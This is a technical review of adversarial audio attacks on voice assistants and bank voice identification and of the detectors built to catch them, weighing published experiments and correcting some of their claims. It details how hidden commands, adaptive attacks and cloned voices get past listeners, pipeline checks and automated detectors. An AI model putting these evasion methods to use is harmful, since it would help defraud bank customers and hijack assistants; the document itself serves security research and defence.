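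Travers and colleagues say that researchers also dispute the use of online listening tests to support claims of imperceptibility, because experimenters can't easily control participants' hearing or equipment. They recommend a soundproof room and controlled headphones, and limited their own online test to the weaker claim of plausibility. A soundproof room is sensible for testing a claim that nobody can hear a change, but it is too favourable to the defender in this threat model, because an owner at home has to listen over household noise, such as a dishwasher.

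### Numbers in place of listeners

Researchers often report a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the recording with that of the perturbation. A higher ratio means a quieter perturbation, but not necessarily a less noticeable one. In Ettenhofer's results, the ratio averaged 22.7 decibels for the attack that limited only the perturbation's size and 7.1 for the masked attack. The masked perturbation thus had roughly 37 times as much energy relative to the recording, yet listeners rated the recordings containing it clean more than twice as often.

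More recent work aims to check existing audio measures against human hearing and train a better one from listeners' ratings. For *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025), 200 volunteers rated 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips, with at least five ratings per pair. The clips covered six types of perturbation. In a related test, volunteers heard two altered versions and chose the one closer to the original. The earlier speech studies collected far fewer judgements and mostly used them to test a particular attack.

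The listening conditions are still far from those of the assistant scenario. The volunteers could compare the clips with the original, and they had good headphones and a quiet room. The clips were also music rather than spoken commands, so the study doesn't establish how often an unsuspecting owner would notice an attack. The older speech tests don't establish this either for assistants that pass speech directly to a language model.

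### Getting through the air

In most of the masked attacks above, the researchers fed the files directly into the recogniser, but an attack on an assistant has to pass through a loudspeaker, a room with echoes, and a microphone.

When Qin and colleagues tested their masked attack in simulated rooms with different sizes and echoes, its success rate fell from 100% on direct input to 0%. They then optimised the perturbation over many simulated rooms, which raised success to about 50% in rooms not used in the optimisation. But 83% of listeners heard noise in the new clips, compared with 6% for clean clips in the same test.

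In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) hid three short phrases, such as "open the door", in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song. They played each of the six combinations ten times in a real room, with a loudspeaker about half a metre from the microphone, and the attack succeeded every time. The attacks also worked over FM radio.

The researchers then played each clip to 25 people, three times, with a more revealing question each time:

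- *Did you hear anything abnormal?* Between 32% and 56% said yes, depending on the clip. One person compared it to a bad Skype connection, and another heard what sounded like birds in the background.
- *A voice is included. Did you hear any words?* Nobody heard the hidden phrase.
- *Which of these eight phrases was it?* At most 8% (two people) chose correctly, and most said they weren't sure.

Yakura and Sakuma conclude that the attacks are almost unnoticeable. The last two answers support this for the command itself, but the first is harder to interpret because the paper describes no test with unaltered music. Some listeners would presumably have called the original clips abnormal too, since 19% of Qin's listeners heard noise in clean speech. Yakura and Sakuma also cite CommanderSong, an earlier attack on songs. About 65% of its listeners noticed abnormal noise, but only 2.2% realised that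 the words had changed.

Ettenhofer and colleagues tested attacks in a real office. Even attacks optimised for simulated rooms never produced the full target phrase until the researchers matched the simulated echo to that office, and then only 8.4% succeeded. Other groups have done better. Ettenhofer and colleagues mention one attack that worked from up to six metres away. Its designers shaped the added sound like natural background noise, such as bird chirps, aiming for a plausible sound rather than an imperceptible change.

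In the studies that tested both playback in a room and human listeners, attacks that worked in the room were usually audible, but people mostly couldn't tell that the sound was a command.

### The assistant's reply and the empty house

Gilmer and colleagues object that an assistant that answers aloud reveals even an attack whose command is perfectly inaudible. The listening tests measure only whether the owner can hear the command, but the owner can also observe the attack's effects through the spoken reply, which masking the command does not hide.

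Carlini and colleagues had considered a simple form of this control in their work on hidden commands, where the device beeps, vibrates or flashes a light whenever it accepts a command. An attacker could drown out the beep with a loud noise, but that might startle the owner. Cancelling the beep with an opposite sound wave was nearly impossible, even in a mathematical model that greatly simplified the attacker's job.

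People may learn to ignore such signals, as they often ignore security warnings, and a signal only helps if somebody is present and can still undo the action. An owner who is told "Message sent" learns about the attack too late to stop the message. Schönherr and colleagues mention that television adverts have already set off unwanted shopping orders on Amazon devices. The adverts contained ordinary spoken commands, which anybody in the room could have heard and understood.

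If nobody is home, the attacker has no reason to hide the command. A plain spoken command is easier to make and often works better. In the 2016 phone test, garbling reduced correct recognition from 85% to 60% across the three commands. With either kind of command, the attacker still has to get a sound into the house.

A hidden command therefore seems most useful when the owner is close enough to stop a plain command, but the assistant's reply is silent, easy to miss, or too late. It could also plausibly be useful in a broadcast. If a radio station played "open the door" in a clear voice, many listeners would notice and somebody would probably complain within minutes. A hidden version could run for longer. These cases are realistic enough to matter, but they are only a small share of the cases in which a person is in the room.

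### Dompteur

A defender can also change the recogniser to make attacks easier for the listener to notice. In *DOMPTEUR*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) accept that some attacks will succeed and try to make them audible.

Dompteur is a modified version of Kaldi with two filters. One removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which contribute little to speech. The other uses the attacks' masking model to calculate the hearing threshold for each part of the recording, then deletes everything that doesn't exceed that threshold by more than a margin, Φ. With Φ = 0, it deletes only what people supposedly can't hear. A larger margin also deletes some quiet but audible sound. The researchers then trained the recogniser on filtered speech.

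Ordinary recognisers seem to use inaudible sound. Unmodified Kaldi's word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74% on filtered speech, although the filter should have removed only sounds people can't hear. Dompteur's error rate on filtered speech was 6.10% at Φ = 0 and 7.83% at Φ = 14, so a wide margin makes recognition less accurate for ordinary users.

The researchers first ran the original masked attack against Dompteur. As expected, it never succeeded, because the filter deletes exactly the parts of the sound where that attack hides its perturbation. The more informative test used a white-box adaptive attacker, who accounted for both filters when calculating the perturbation and could make it any size. The attacker tried to get 50 speech clips transcribed as "send secret financial report". The table shows the best result for each clip across four optimisation settings. The ratio covers successful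 attacks only, and a negative value means the perturbation had more energy than the speech.

| System and attack | Successful attacks | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi, no masking | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Unmodified Kaldi, masked | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
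| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | none |

The paper's headline figure is the 24.33 decibels of noise that Dompteur forces attackers to add on average. That is the difference between the masked attack on unmodified Kaldi and the attack at Φ = 12, where only two clips succeeded, both very noisy. At Φ = 0 every attack succeeded, with about 5 decibels more noise than the masked attack. The result at Φ = 12 is still impressive, but mostly because nearly all the attacks failed.

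Attacks are easier to carry out when hidden in music. At Φ = 6, 45 of 50 such attacks succeeded, with an average ratio of 16 decibels. Eisenhofer and colleagues caution that music tends to produce higher ratios for a similar amount of added noise, and say that these clips sound about as distorted as the others.

They also recruited 355 people online to rate the quality of original and attacked clips. Listeners could clearly distinguish the attacks on Dompteur from the originals. They had the original to compare with, as in Schönherr's quality test, so the result doesn't show how many people would notice a single attack at Φ = 0 in everyday life. At Φ = 12, where the perturbation in the speech clips had roughly 36 times the energy of the speech, it is hard to imagine anyone missing it.

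Even then, the listener hears noise, not the words "send secret financial report". Eisenhofer and colleagues call their work a first step and would ultimately like attacks to need changes so large that people hear the hidden phrase itself. Until then, Dompteur largely pushes attackers back towards the noisy commands of 2016, and its benefit depends on somebody being there to find the noise strange.

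## Bank voice identification with checks inside the audio pipeline

A bank that identifies callers by voice can observe much more than the owner of a smart speaker can. It receives the signal itself, processes it in several steps, and can inspect the result of each step. Travers and colleagues built their 2021 paper around this difference and argue that most earlier audio attacks would do badly against a bank.

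Voice login appeals to banks partly because criminals already have the personal details that banks usually use to identify customers. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, quotes James Lee of the non-profit Identity Theft Resource Center as saying that Social Security numbers, driving licence numbers and addresses are readily available.

### From the microphone to a name

Travers and colleagues number the stages of the pipeline backwards, because the final classification is the only step that every system has:

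- Stage 4 is the sound wave in the air.
- Stage 3 is the digital recording.
- Stage 2 covers the intermediate features that the system calculates from the recording.
- Stage 1 is the input to the model, for example a finished spectrogram.
- Stage 0 is the model's last layer, which gives each known speaker a probability.

The attacks targeted three pipelines. X-vector uses hand-designed features that imitate human hearing, VGGVox treats the spectrogram as an image, and SincNet takes the recording directly and learns its own processing. The task for each was to identify which of 2,484 speakers was talking in a clip from LibriSpeech, a public collection of people reading aloud.

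A caller can normally change only the sound or the digital recording. But if a bank's app calculates the spectrogram on the customer's phone and sends it to the server, an attacker can replace the app, or tamper with its traffic, and submit a spectrogram that never came from a recording. The bank can still check whatever reaches its servers.

### Overt, covert and surreptitious attacks

Travers and colleagues consider imperceptibility the wrong goal for an attacker, because nobody can really verify it and a plausible clip is enough. (The researchers noticed that their own ability to hear the changes varied with volume and concentration.)

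The paper therefore classifies attacks by the controls the attacker has to get past. It splits the set of controls, *C*, into *M*, the checks by people, and *F*, the checks on the pipeline. A covert attack gets past *M* but not *F*, and a surreptitious one gets past both. A third class, the overt attack, makes no attempt to get past *M*.

The definition of "overt" is awkward because it depends on what the attacker tried to do, while the other two definitions depend on what happened. The paper also applies it inconsistently, later calling one attack overt because over 90% of listeners flagged it, although its designers had worked hard to fool listeners. It is simpler to judge all three by the outcome and call an attack overt if a human control catches it.

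### Three cheap checks

One proposed check turns the spectrogram back into sound to detect the noise-covered recordings of Abdullah and colleagues. In one version of their attack, the attacker adds noise at frequencies above those of speech. The pipeline filters out this noise before computing the spectrogram, so the model receives nearly clean speech, while a person nearby hears mostly noise. Existing algorithms can approximately rebuild a recording from its spectrogram, so a clerk who plays the rebuilt version should hear the speech.

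Travers and colleagues did not test this check. The reasoning behind it seems sound, but it's less clear that a bank would need the check. To fool a speaker model this way, the attacker must start with a recording of the customer that the model already accepts. The noise is there to stop the victim from understanding the recording, because the victim is close by in Abdullah's scenario. The victim isn't present on a call to a bank, so the attacker could play the original recording. Travers and colleagues point out that many commercial systems already have some defence against replayed recordings.

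The second check looks for a symmetry that every real sound has. Take four measurements of a sound, (1, 2, 3, 0). The Fourier transform, which is the calculation behind a spectrogram, turns them into four complex numbers with sizes 6, 2.83, 2 and 2.83. The match between the second and the fourth is no coincidence. For any *N* real measurements, numbering the results *X* from 0,

|*X*(*k*)| = |*X*(*N* − *k*)|.

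Many programs calculate only half of the results for this reason, but VGGVox keeps both halves. An attacker who edits its spectrogram value by value will almost certainly break the symmetry. Travers and colleagues tested for symmetry with one line of code and caught every attack that edited the spectrogram directly. The test should also raise no false alarms, which is rare. But it can't detect attacks that alter the recording, because an altered recording is still a real sound and its spectrogram is still symmetric.

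An adaptive attacker can pass this check by changing both halves equally. When the researchers tried this, the attack worked but needed a perturbation twice as large. They also reported that it took over a hundred times more computing, but they were comparing a 100-step adaptive attack with a one-step attack that ignored the symmetry and still needed a smaller change. The adaptive attack would presumably take only slightly more computing than a 100-step attack that ignored the symmetry. A bank can avoid the problem entirely by calculating the spectrogram on its own server.

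The third check is a low-pass filter, which removes everything above a chosen frequency. An earlier attack by Taori and colleagues puts its changes between 7 and 8 kHz because people are less sensitive to high frequencies. Ordinary phone equipment weakens this band. The attack uses a genetic algorithm, which tries many random changes and combines the best ones, and it doesn't need the model's internals.

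Travers and colleagues adapted this attack to speaker identification and ran it on 150 clips. After 1,000 rounds, VGGVox identified only 31.3% of the clips correctly. With a filter at 7 kHz, it identified 79.3%. A stricter filter at 6.5 kHz raised this to 92%, close to the model's normal accuracy of about 93%.

The filter removes most of the perturbation and lets the call continue without raising an alarm, so an honest caller is unlikely to notice it. The experiment's main gap is that it did not test an attacker who knew about the filter and adapted to it. Such an attacker would move the changes to lower frequencies, where people hear them better. A clerk listening to the call would then be more useful, but only if the altered audio sounds odd for a phone call.

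### Hiding from the ear and the spectrogram together

Travers and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get past the listener and the pipeline checks at once. They first tried making one clip's internal features match those of another person's clip, which had worked against detectors for images. On audio, this method needed much larger changes than an ordinary attack.

Their second attempt did better. The ordinary white-box attack, which they used as a baseline, treats the whole pipeline as a single function and repeatedly adjusts the recording to make the model more wrong. The new attack also penalises changes to the spectrogram. It looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

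(1 − λ) × ℓ − λ × ‖σ(*x*) − σ(*x* + δ)‖₂, with no entry of δ larger than ε.

Here ℓ measures how wrong the model is about the speaker, σ computes the spectrogram, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping the change to the spectrogram small. Suppose one perturbation gives ℓ = 4 and changes the spectrogram by 8, while another gives ℓ = 3.5 and changes it by 4. With λ = 0, the first scores higher, 4 against 3.5. With λ = 0.25, the second scores higher, 2.5 against 2, because it is nearly as effective and changes the spectrogram half as much.

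The equation printed in the paper has the weights the other way round, with λ on ℓ and 1 − λ on the spectrogram. This must be a slip, because in the text and graphs λ = 0 is the baseline attack and higher values mean more stealth. Under the printed equation, λ = 0 would leave only the stealth term, and the best attack would be to leave the audio unchanged.

The best setting was λ = 0.25. For an attack that reduced accuracy to 40%, the largest change to the spectrogram halved, while the largest change to the recording grew only by a factor of 1.25. With λ = 0.75, the change to the spectrogram grew because the attacker had to change the recording much more to fool the model. The advantage also disappeared once the limit on the audio perturbation reached about 0.001, which is very quiet if 1 is full volume, as it presumably is.

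Half the trace may still be enough to trigger an alarm. Travers and colleagues didn't run a spectrogram detector against these clips, so the experiment shows only that the attack is harder to detect than the baseline. They also measured the trace as a difference from the original recording, which a bank never receives. In practice, a bank would have to judge whether the spectrogram looks normal for a phone call. A smaller difference from the original probably helps the attacker pass that check, but nobody measured how much.

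These attacks were also untargeted. An untargeted attack suits a known fraudster who wants to avoid recognition, but getting into a customer's account requires a targeted one. The researchers say that white-box attackers can do both effectively, but the difference between the two was large for black-box attackers.

### Attackers who cannot see the pipeline

Someone attacking a real bank probably doesn't know its model or how it processes sound. Travers and colleagues gave this attacker a surrogate, a substitute model the attacker can inspect. They calculated perturbations on SincNet and tried the resulting clips on VGGVox and X-vector.

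Attacks that only had to cause a wrong answer transferred well and could reduce VGGVox's accuracy from 93% to 0%. But they needed perturbations ten to a hundred times larger than the white-box attack did. Using more steps made transfer worse, because the perturbation became too specific to SincNet.

Adding a stealth term didn't help. SincNet has no explicit spectrogram, so the researchers penalised changes to its internal layers instead. This reduced the changes inside SincNet but increased the trace in VGGVox's spectrogram. The two models often give the same answer but use different intermediate features, so reducing the changes in one model's features doesn't reduce them in the other's. Methods that estimate gradients by sending many queries don't solve this either, since the answers contain no information about intermediate features. The researchers classify the black-box attack as covert.

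This failure may be less reassuring than it looks. Calculating a spectrogram requires no trained parameters, only a few settings, such as the frame length, which are often standard. A black-box attacker could plausibly guess them and penalise changes to an actual spectrogram without knowing the model. The paper doesn't test this.

Impersonating a chosen speaker was much harder. Even with several surrogates trained to imitate the target model, only 1.2% of clips produced the intended name. When any of five names counted as a success, the figure rose to 6.4%. Travers and colleagues call this 160 times better than a random guess, but a random guess is five times as likely to succeed when five names count, so about 32 times is fairer.

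### What briefly trained listeners noticed

A bank can also have staff listen to calls. Travers and colleagues used online workers in place of trained staff in their listening study. They trained the workers on six clips labelled with the correct ratings: two genuine, two crude attacks and two from the baseline attack. They kept 119 of 150 submissions and rejected those from workers who rated a plain tone as normal, admitted answering at random or said they couldn't hear the clips.

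| Clips | Rated abnormal |
|---|---|
| Speech with an added tone | 94.4% |
| Devil's Whisper | 93.7% |
| Feature-matching attack, ε = 0.1 | 75.63% |
| Joint attack, ε = 0.1 | 61.77% |
| Genuine, noisy | 46.22% |
| Genuine, chosen at random | 30.04% |

The paper describes the joint attack's 61.77% as 15 percentage points "below" noisy genuine speech, but listeners flagged it 15 points more often. This matters little to the attacker, who would use much smaller changes. At ε = 0.001, listeners rated both the baseline and the joint attack normal almost as often as the cleanest genuine clips, and at least 13.74 points more often than the random genuine ones. The attacks outscored the random clips because the researchers had chosen fairly clean recordings to attack, while the random clips could contain noise. A real attacker could also choose a clean recording.

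The 93.7% figure for *Devil's Whisper* needs more careful interpretation. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) tried to control smart speakers through commands hidden in songs. They sent about 1,500 queries to each commercial speech service, trained a rough copy of it on the answers, and combined that copy with a more advanced open-source recogniser. They counted a song as successful if it triggered the command at least twice in up to 30 plays. By that standard, at least one song worked on the devices for 98% of the commands they tried.

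In the researchers' own listening test, which produced 70 usable questionnaires, participants described the clips as normal music in 17.5% of answers, reported noise in 66.4% and reported talking in 16.1%. Nobody recognised half the words of a command on first hearing, and only 1.4% did on the second. When the researchers simply mixed a spoken command into the song, 42.9% recognised it on first hearing.

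None of Chen's listeners could make out the command, while nearly all of Travers's called the clips abnormal. These results are compatible because Chen's listeners were judging music, while Travers's were judging whether a clip belonged in a voice login. An ordinary song would presumably have scored badly there too, but Travers and colleagues report no test with unaltered songs. Another limitation is that Devil's Whisper makes a machine recognize particular words, which doesn't help a caller sound like a particular customer. The result does support the narrower point that hiding a command in music can work in a living room but be useless on a call to a bank.

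### Screening every call or reviewing a disputed one

Listeners who flag about 30% of genuine clips would raise far too many false alarms to screen every call. But Travers and colleagues mostly have in mind trained staff who investigate a login after a customer reports suspicious activity.

Listening for oddness can be more useful after a complaint, because fraud is much more common among disputed calls. Suppose staff review 100 disputed calls, half of them fraudulent, and flag calls at the rates in the table. If the fraudsters used an obvious attack like Devil's Whisper, staff would flag about 47 of the 50 fraudulent calls and 15 of the 50 genuine ones. About three-quarters of the flagged calls would then be fraudulent, which is enough to justify a closer look. But if the fraudsters used the joint attack at ε = 0.001, listening would not help even after a complaint, because listeners flagged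 those clips less often than random genuine speech.

A reviewer at the bank can compare a disputed call with an older call from the same customer, as well as judge whether it sounds odd. The perturbation changes which speaker the model identifies, but the recording still sounds like the attacker to a person, so the reviewer would often hear two different people. The workers in the listening study could not make this comparison, and neither can a clerk who has never spoken to the customer.

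Reviewers can also look at the spectrogram. Travers and colleagues used a free audio editor to open a published clip from Kenansville, an attack that removes faint parts of speech. They found missing components and patches of unusually strong high frequencies. The researchers think such patches could confirm an attack when there is already good reason for suspicion, such as unusual account activity, but they don't prove one on their own.

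Knowing what to listen for helps too, as it does with garbled commands. For this reason, the demonstration page for *Devil's Whisper* suggests testing the clips on people who don't know the hidden commands. A fraud investigator does know what to listen for, but the investigation starts after the login, and possibly after the money has gone.

### Cloned voices need no perturbation

A cloned voice is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. In early 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox used one to pass the voice check on his own Lloyds Bank account, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. He uploaded five minutes of speech to a free service from the voice generation company ElevenLabs and, after some adjustments, got access to his balances and recent transactions. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*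 (2025) reports that independent security auditors have since broken into deployed bank systems with easily available cloning tools.

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often deepfake speech fools a speaker verifier, which decides only whether a caller is the person they claim to be. The verifier turns each recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice and accepts the caller if the list is similar enough to the customer's stored one. The researchers set the similarity threshold so that the verifier would wrongly accept only 0.01% of ordinary impostors.

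They then trained three open-source cloning tools on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. The verifier accepted 43.1% of the clones from one tool, 56.2% from another and 82.7% from the third, making clones thousands of times more likely to get through than ordinary impostors. The clones' average similarity scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, while two genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8.

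According to the paper's summary, clones easily bypass commercial systems, but the verifier in the paper is a research model that the researchers trained on public data. A bank's product might do better or worse. Cox's experiment and the security audits are better evidence that deployed systems are vulnerable, though they don't give a success rate.

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which commercial tools needed only a few seconds of audio to produce voice clones that often fooled human listeners. So a clone can sound plausible to a clerk, and it may also pass a comparison with an older call, which a perturbed recording of the attacker's own voice would fail.

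The three checks from 2021 wouldn't help much either. A clone rebuilt from its spectrogram still sounds like the customer. A clone played as audio has the same symmetry as any real sound, and the attacker doesn't need frequencies above 7 kHz. A good clone is therefore already surreptitious relative to a clerk and those three checks, without being optimised against them. Stopping it requires a check for synthetic speech. Hong and colleagues tested one whose error rate rose from 0.83% to 24.84% on cloning systems that weren't in its training data.

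Clones also weaken the case for the black-box attack. Travers and colleagues trained their surrogate on recordings of the same speakers that the target model was built to identify. An attacker with such recordings of a customer can clone the customer's voice instead, which seems far more promising than a perturbation that produced the intended name 1.2% of the time. Travers and colleagues concluded that researchers had been too pessimistic about robustness in audio because they had ignored the defender's other controls. That may well be right for perturbations, but it doesn't apply to bank voice identification as a whole.

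### What banks observe besides the voice

Hong and colleagues conclude that a voice check alone is unlikely to be reliable and recommend combining it with other kinds of proof. Companies that sell call security have also started to monitor the whole conversation. McConvey (2026) reports in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* that Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop are adding continuous detection of fraud and AI agents. A caller who passes the login with one good clip must then keep up the imitation while answering unexpected questions, which gives the defender more chances to detect an impostor but also more chances to raise a false alarm.

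Some fraud bypasses a bank's voice check on callers because the cloned voice is used to deceive the customer. PCBB's *Voice Clones and Bank Fraud* (2026), a newsletter for community banks, describes a Los Angeles man who heard his son's cloned voice pleading for $25,000 in bail. The man withdrew the money and handed it over himself. Even a perfect voice check would have accepted him, because he was the genuine customer. To catch this kind of fraud, a bank has to look at the transaction and ask why a customer suddenly wants so much cash.

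When a voice system locks out a genuine customer, who may just have a cold or a bad line, the bank typically falls back on a PIN, security questions or a human agent, according to the 2025 survey. These backups have the weaknesses that voice identification was supposed to remove.

A fallback also differs from the controls in *C*, all of which an attacker has to pass, because it gives the attacker another way in. Someone who has bought the answers to a customer's security questions can fail the voice check on purpose and wait for the bank to ask those questions.

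## Automatic detectors placed beside a classifier

Each of the bank's checks tested for one particular trace, such as a broken symmetry. A detector inspects each input once and is meant to recognise attacks in general. If it raises an alarm, the system withholds its answer, which researchers call a reject option.

Suppose a detector rejects any clip whose suspicion score is above a threshold. Five genuine clips score 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6, while five attacks score 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9. With a threshold of 4, the detector catches four attacks but rejects one genuine clip. With a threshold of 6, it rejects no genuine clips but misses two attacks. No threshold avoids both errors, because the scores overlap.

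Some papers summarise this trade-off with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine input, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.9 in this example, and 0.5 for a useless detector. Other papers report accuracy, the share of inputs that the detector sorts correctly. If half the test inputs are attacks, a detector that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 50%.

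### Ten detectors for images

By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label attacked images correctly had failed, and researchers were turning to detection as an apparently easier task. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, mostly on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They used three attackers:

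- An unaware attacker fools the classifier without knowing that a detector exists.
- An attacker with partial knowledge knows the detector's design and how its owner trained it, but has to train a copy on other data.
- An attacker with full knowledge also has the trained detector.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use. The original tests had often used weak attacks. One detector caught 99% of weak attacks but only 81% of stronger ones, with a false positive rate of 28%.

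The table shows results for four approaches. "Larger" means that the average Euclidean length of the change is greater than in an attack on the same classifier without a detector.

| What the detector inspects | Unaware attacker | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image, using a second network or an extra "attack" label | Catches 98% on digits; on photographs, 70% at a 40% false positive rate | 98% of attacks succeed | All succeed; changes about 10% larger on digits |
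| The classifier's inner layers, using a second network | Catches 81% at a 28% false positive rate | 84% succeed, or 98% with larger changes | Attack evades the detector; changes 34% larger |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | Works on digits, fails on photographs | Works as well as with full knowledge | Attack evades the detector on digits; changes 86% larger and starting to show |
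| Stability when random parts of the network are off | Catches 75% on digits, 95% on photographs | 90% succeed on digits, or 98% with larger changes | 98% succeed; changes 80% larger on digits, five times larger on photographs |

Even the fivefold increase in the changes to photographs was invisible, because the original changes were so small. When the attacker had full knowledge, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

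Carlini and Wagner attacked a separate detector by merging it with the classifier into one model with an extra label, "attack", which the model outputs whenever the detector would raise an alarm. They then ran an ordinary targeted attack on the merged model. Any image that gets the chosen wrong label also avoids the alarm.

This method initially failed against the detector that switches off random parts of the network. The detector still caught 60% of attacks because its uncertainty score was badly scaled for the attack's search procedure. The researchers instead sampled several fixed versions of the network and looked for an image that fooled all of them, which succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust. A failed adaptive attack is therefore only weak evidence for a defence, unless the attackers tried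 hard to find out why it failed.

Another detector measured fine patterns in the pixels, which were much stronger in attacked MNIST digits than in genuine ones. The difference came from the black border around the digits, where attacks left faint grey marks that genuine images almost never had. The difference disappeared on photographs, and an attacker could avoid it on digits by leaving the border alone.

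Carlini and Wagner recommend testing detectors against attackers who know about them, and reporting the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate. Testing against unaware attackers still has some use, because a detector that fails this easier test will fail the harder ones too. But a high score on it is very weak evidence that the detector will catch attackers who know about it.

### Whether the transcript survives a change

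A detector has more to check in speech recognition than in image classification, because an attack usually has to produce a whole phrase rather than change one label. *WaveGuard* tests how fragile that phrase is by transcribing a clip, altering the sound slightly, and transcribing it again. It raises an alarm if the two transcripts differ too much. In one example, the alteration changed an attacked clip's transcript from "browse to evil dot com" to something close to the speaker's real words, but left the genuine clip's transcript the same.

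The researchers tried five alterations. Three were simple: filtering, storing each measurement with fewer bits, and lowering the sampling rate. The other two reduced the sound to a compact description and rebuilt it. One used a mel spectrogram, which groups frequencies roughly as human hearing does, and the other used linear predictive coding, which relies on a model of the vocal tract.

The detector's accuracy ranged from 83% to 100% on four attacks that were not designed to evade it. On two of them, it caught nearly every adversarial clip with no false alarms. But the test included only 100 genuine clips, so the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 3%.

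The adaptive attacker had to make both the original and the altered version produce the target phrase. The table gives the average size of the largest change, in the 16-bit units used earlier. Without a detector, the attack needed a change of only 81 units.

| Alteration | Largest change | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 92 | 50% |
| Fewer bits | 215 | 50% |
| Lower sampling rate | 342 | 50% |
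| Linear predictive coding | 500 | 86% |
| Linear predictive coding | 2,167 | 50% |
| Mel spectrogram | 500 | 95.5% |
| Mel spectrogram | 2,461 | 50% |

The three simple alterations failed completely. The mel spectrogram held up much better, although the 95.5% somewhat overstates its success, because at that perturbation size only 34% of the attacked clips produced the exact target phrase even before the alteration. To defeat it, the attacker needed a perturbation whose peak was about 18% of the speech's peak. A listener would easily hear that, so much of the benefit, as with Dompteur, depends on somebody listening.

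An earlier audio detector shows why the designers' own adaptive test may not be enough. It transcribed a clip's opening separately and compared the result with the same part of the full transcript. Its designers tested it against attackers who knew part of the method, but other researchers later fooled it every time with very little extra noise, according to *WaveGuard*.

### How sure the recogniser is

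*DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) uses the recogniser's output probabilities, without altering the sound. At each step, the recogniser assigns a probability to every token, such as a character or part of a word. With four tokens, a confident recogniser might assign 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, while an uncertain one might assign 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The median probability is 0.01 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, rises from 0.17 to 1.28.

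DistriBlock averages such numbers over a clip and rejects the clip if the average is unusual for genuine speech. The simplest version learns the normal range from genuine clips alone. Somewhat to the researchers' surprise, the average median worked best, and average entropy was about as good.

The tests covered seven speech recognisers in four languages. Different versions of the detector averaged 90% to 93% accuracy against targeted attacks, with a false positive rate of about 1%. Half of the clips were attacks, so the best version caught roughly 86% of them. The detector did much worse against untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong transcript, with accuracy of 69% to 74% and a false positive rate of 15% to 49%.

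The adaptive attacker added a penalty for scores that differed from those of typical genuine speech. This reduced the detector's average accuracy to between 45% and 61%, close to chance. The perturbation also became much louder. Its average peak had been 31 to 54 decibels below the speech, depending on the recogniser, and was now 5 to 18 decibels below.

Pizarro and colleagues use that noise for a second check. They filter and denoise the clip, then compare the transcripts from before and after, much as WaveGuard does. This separated the adaptive attacks from clean speech with 88% to 97% accuracy. They conclude that either DistriBlock catches an attack or the attack becomes noisy enough for the filter check to catch.

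The second half of that conclusion is less secure. The attacker in these experiments had optimised against the probability check but not the filter check. WaveGuard's simple filter also worked well until an attacker took it into account, and then a change of 92 was enough to get past it. Getting past both checks is presumably harder than getting past one, but the main results don't show how much harder.

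### Whether the speaker stays the same

In speaker recognition, the detector can observe whether a clip still matches the same person after the sound is distorted. *FraudWhistler* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distorts each clip in six ways, such as adding noise or echo, and records how much its similarity to the claimed speaker changes. The detector learns the normal pattern of changes from genuine clips, so it doesn't need examples of attacks.

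FraudWhistler flagged 86% to 94% of attacks across three recognition tasks, and the system refused 6% to 7% of genuine clips. The paper's headline accuracy of 98.7% is higher because it also counts attacks that would have failed without a detector. With no detector, the system resisted 17% to 23% of the attacks. In a room with 60 decibels of background noise, it resisted at least 95% with no detector, so almost any detector would score well there by this measure.

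At the earlier example's million calls a day, refusing 6% of genuine callers would mean about 60,000 refusals.

Wang and colleagues also built an adaptive attack that accounted for all six distortions at once. It succeeded about 75% of the time when the signal-to-noise ratio was somewhat below 15 decibels. They nevertheless report a worst-case accuracy of 84%, because they rely on a person to hear the louder attacks. As the perturbation grows, the detector catches fewer attacks and listeners catch more, and the two detection rates are equal at 84%.

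That figure therefore applies to a detector and a human listener working together, and it probably overstates how well the listener would do. The 31 volunteers knew that they were looking for attacks, and all 60 clips they heard were attacks, so anyone inclined to answer "attack" would have scored well. The test did not measure the human false positive rate, which was high among Travers's listeners. An unattended login would have only the detector, which scored below 84% against louder attacks.

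### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr proves that a good detector would also yield a good classifier. This is a more general reason to doubt detectors than these failures, which could just mean that researchers haven't yet found the right property to measure.

Suppose a detector is robust at distance ε for a genuine input *x* with the correct label *y*. It labels *x* itself correctly, and for every input within ε of *x* it answers either *y* or "reject". Now build a classifier with no reject option. It receives an altered input *x′*, at most ε/2 from *x*, and works as follows:

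1. Run the detector on *x′*. If the detector accepts *x′*, output its label.
2. If the detector rejects *x′*, search all inputs within ε/2 of *x′* for one that the detector accepts, and output that input's label.

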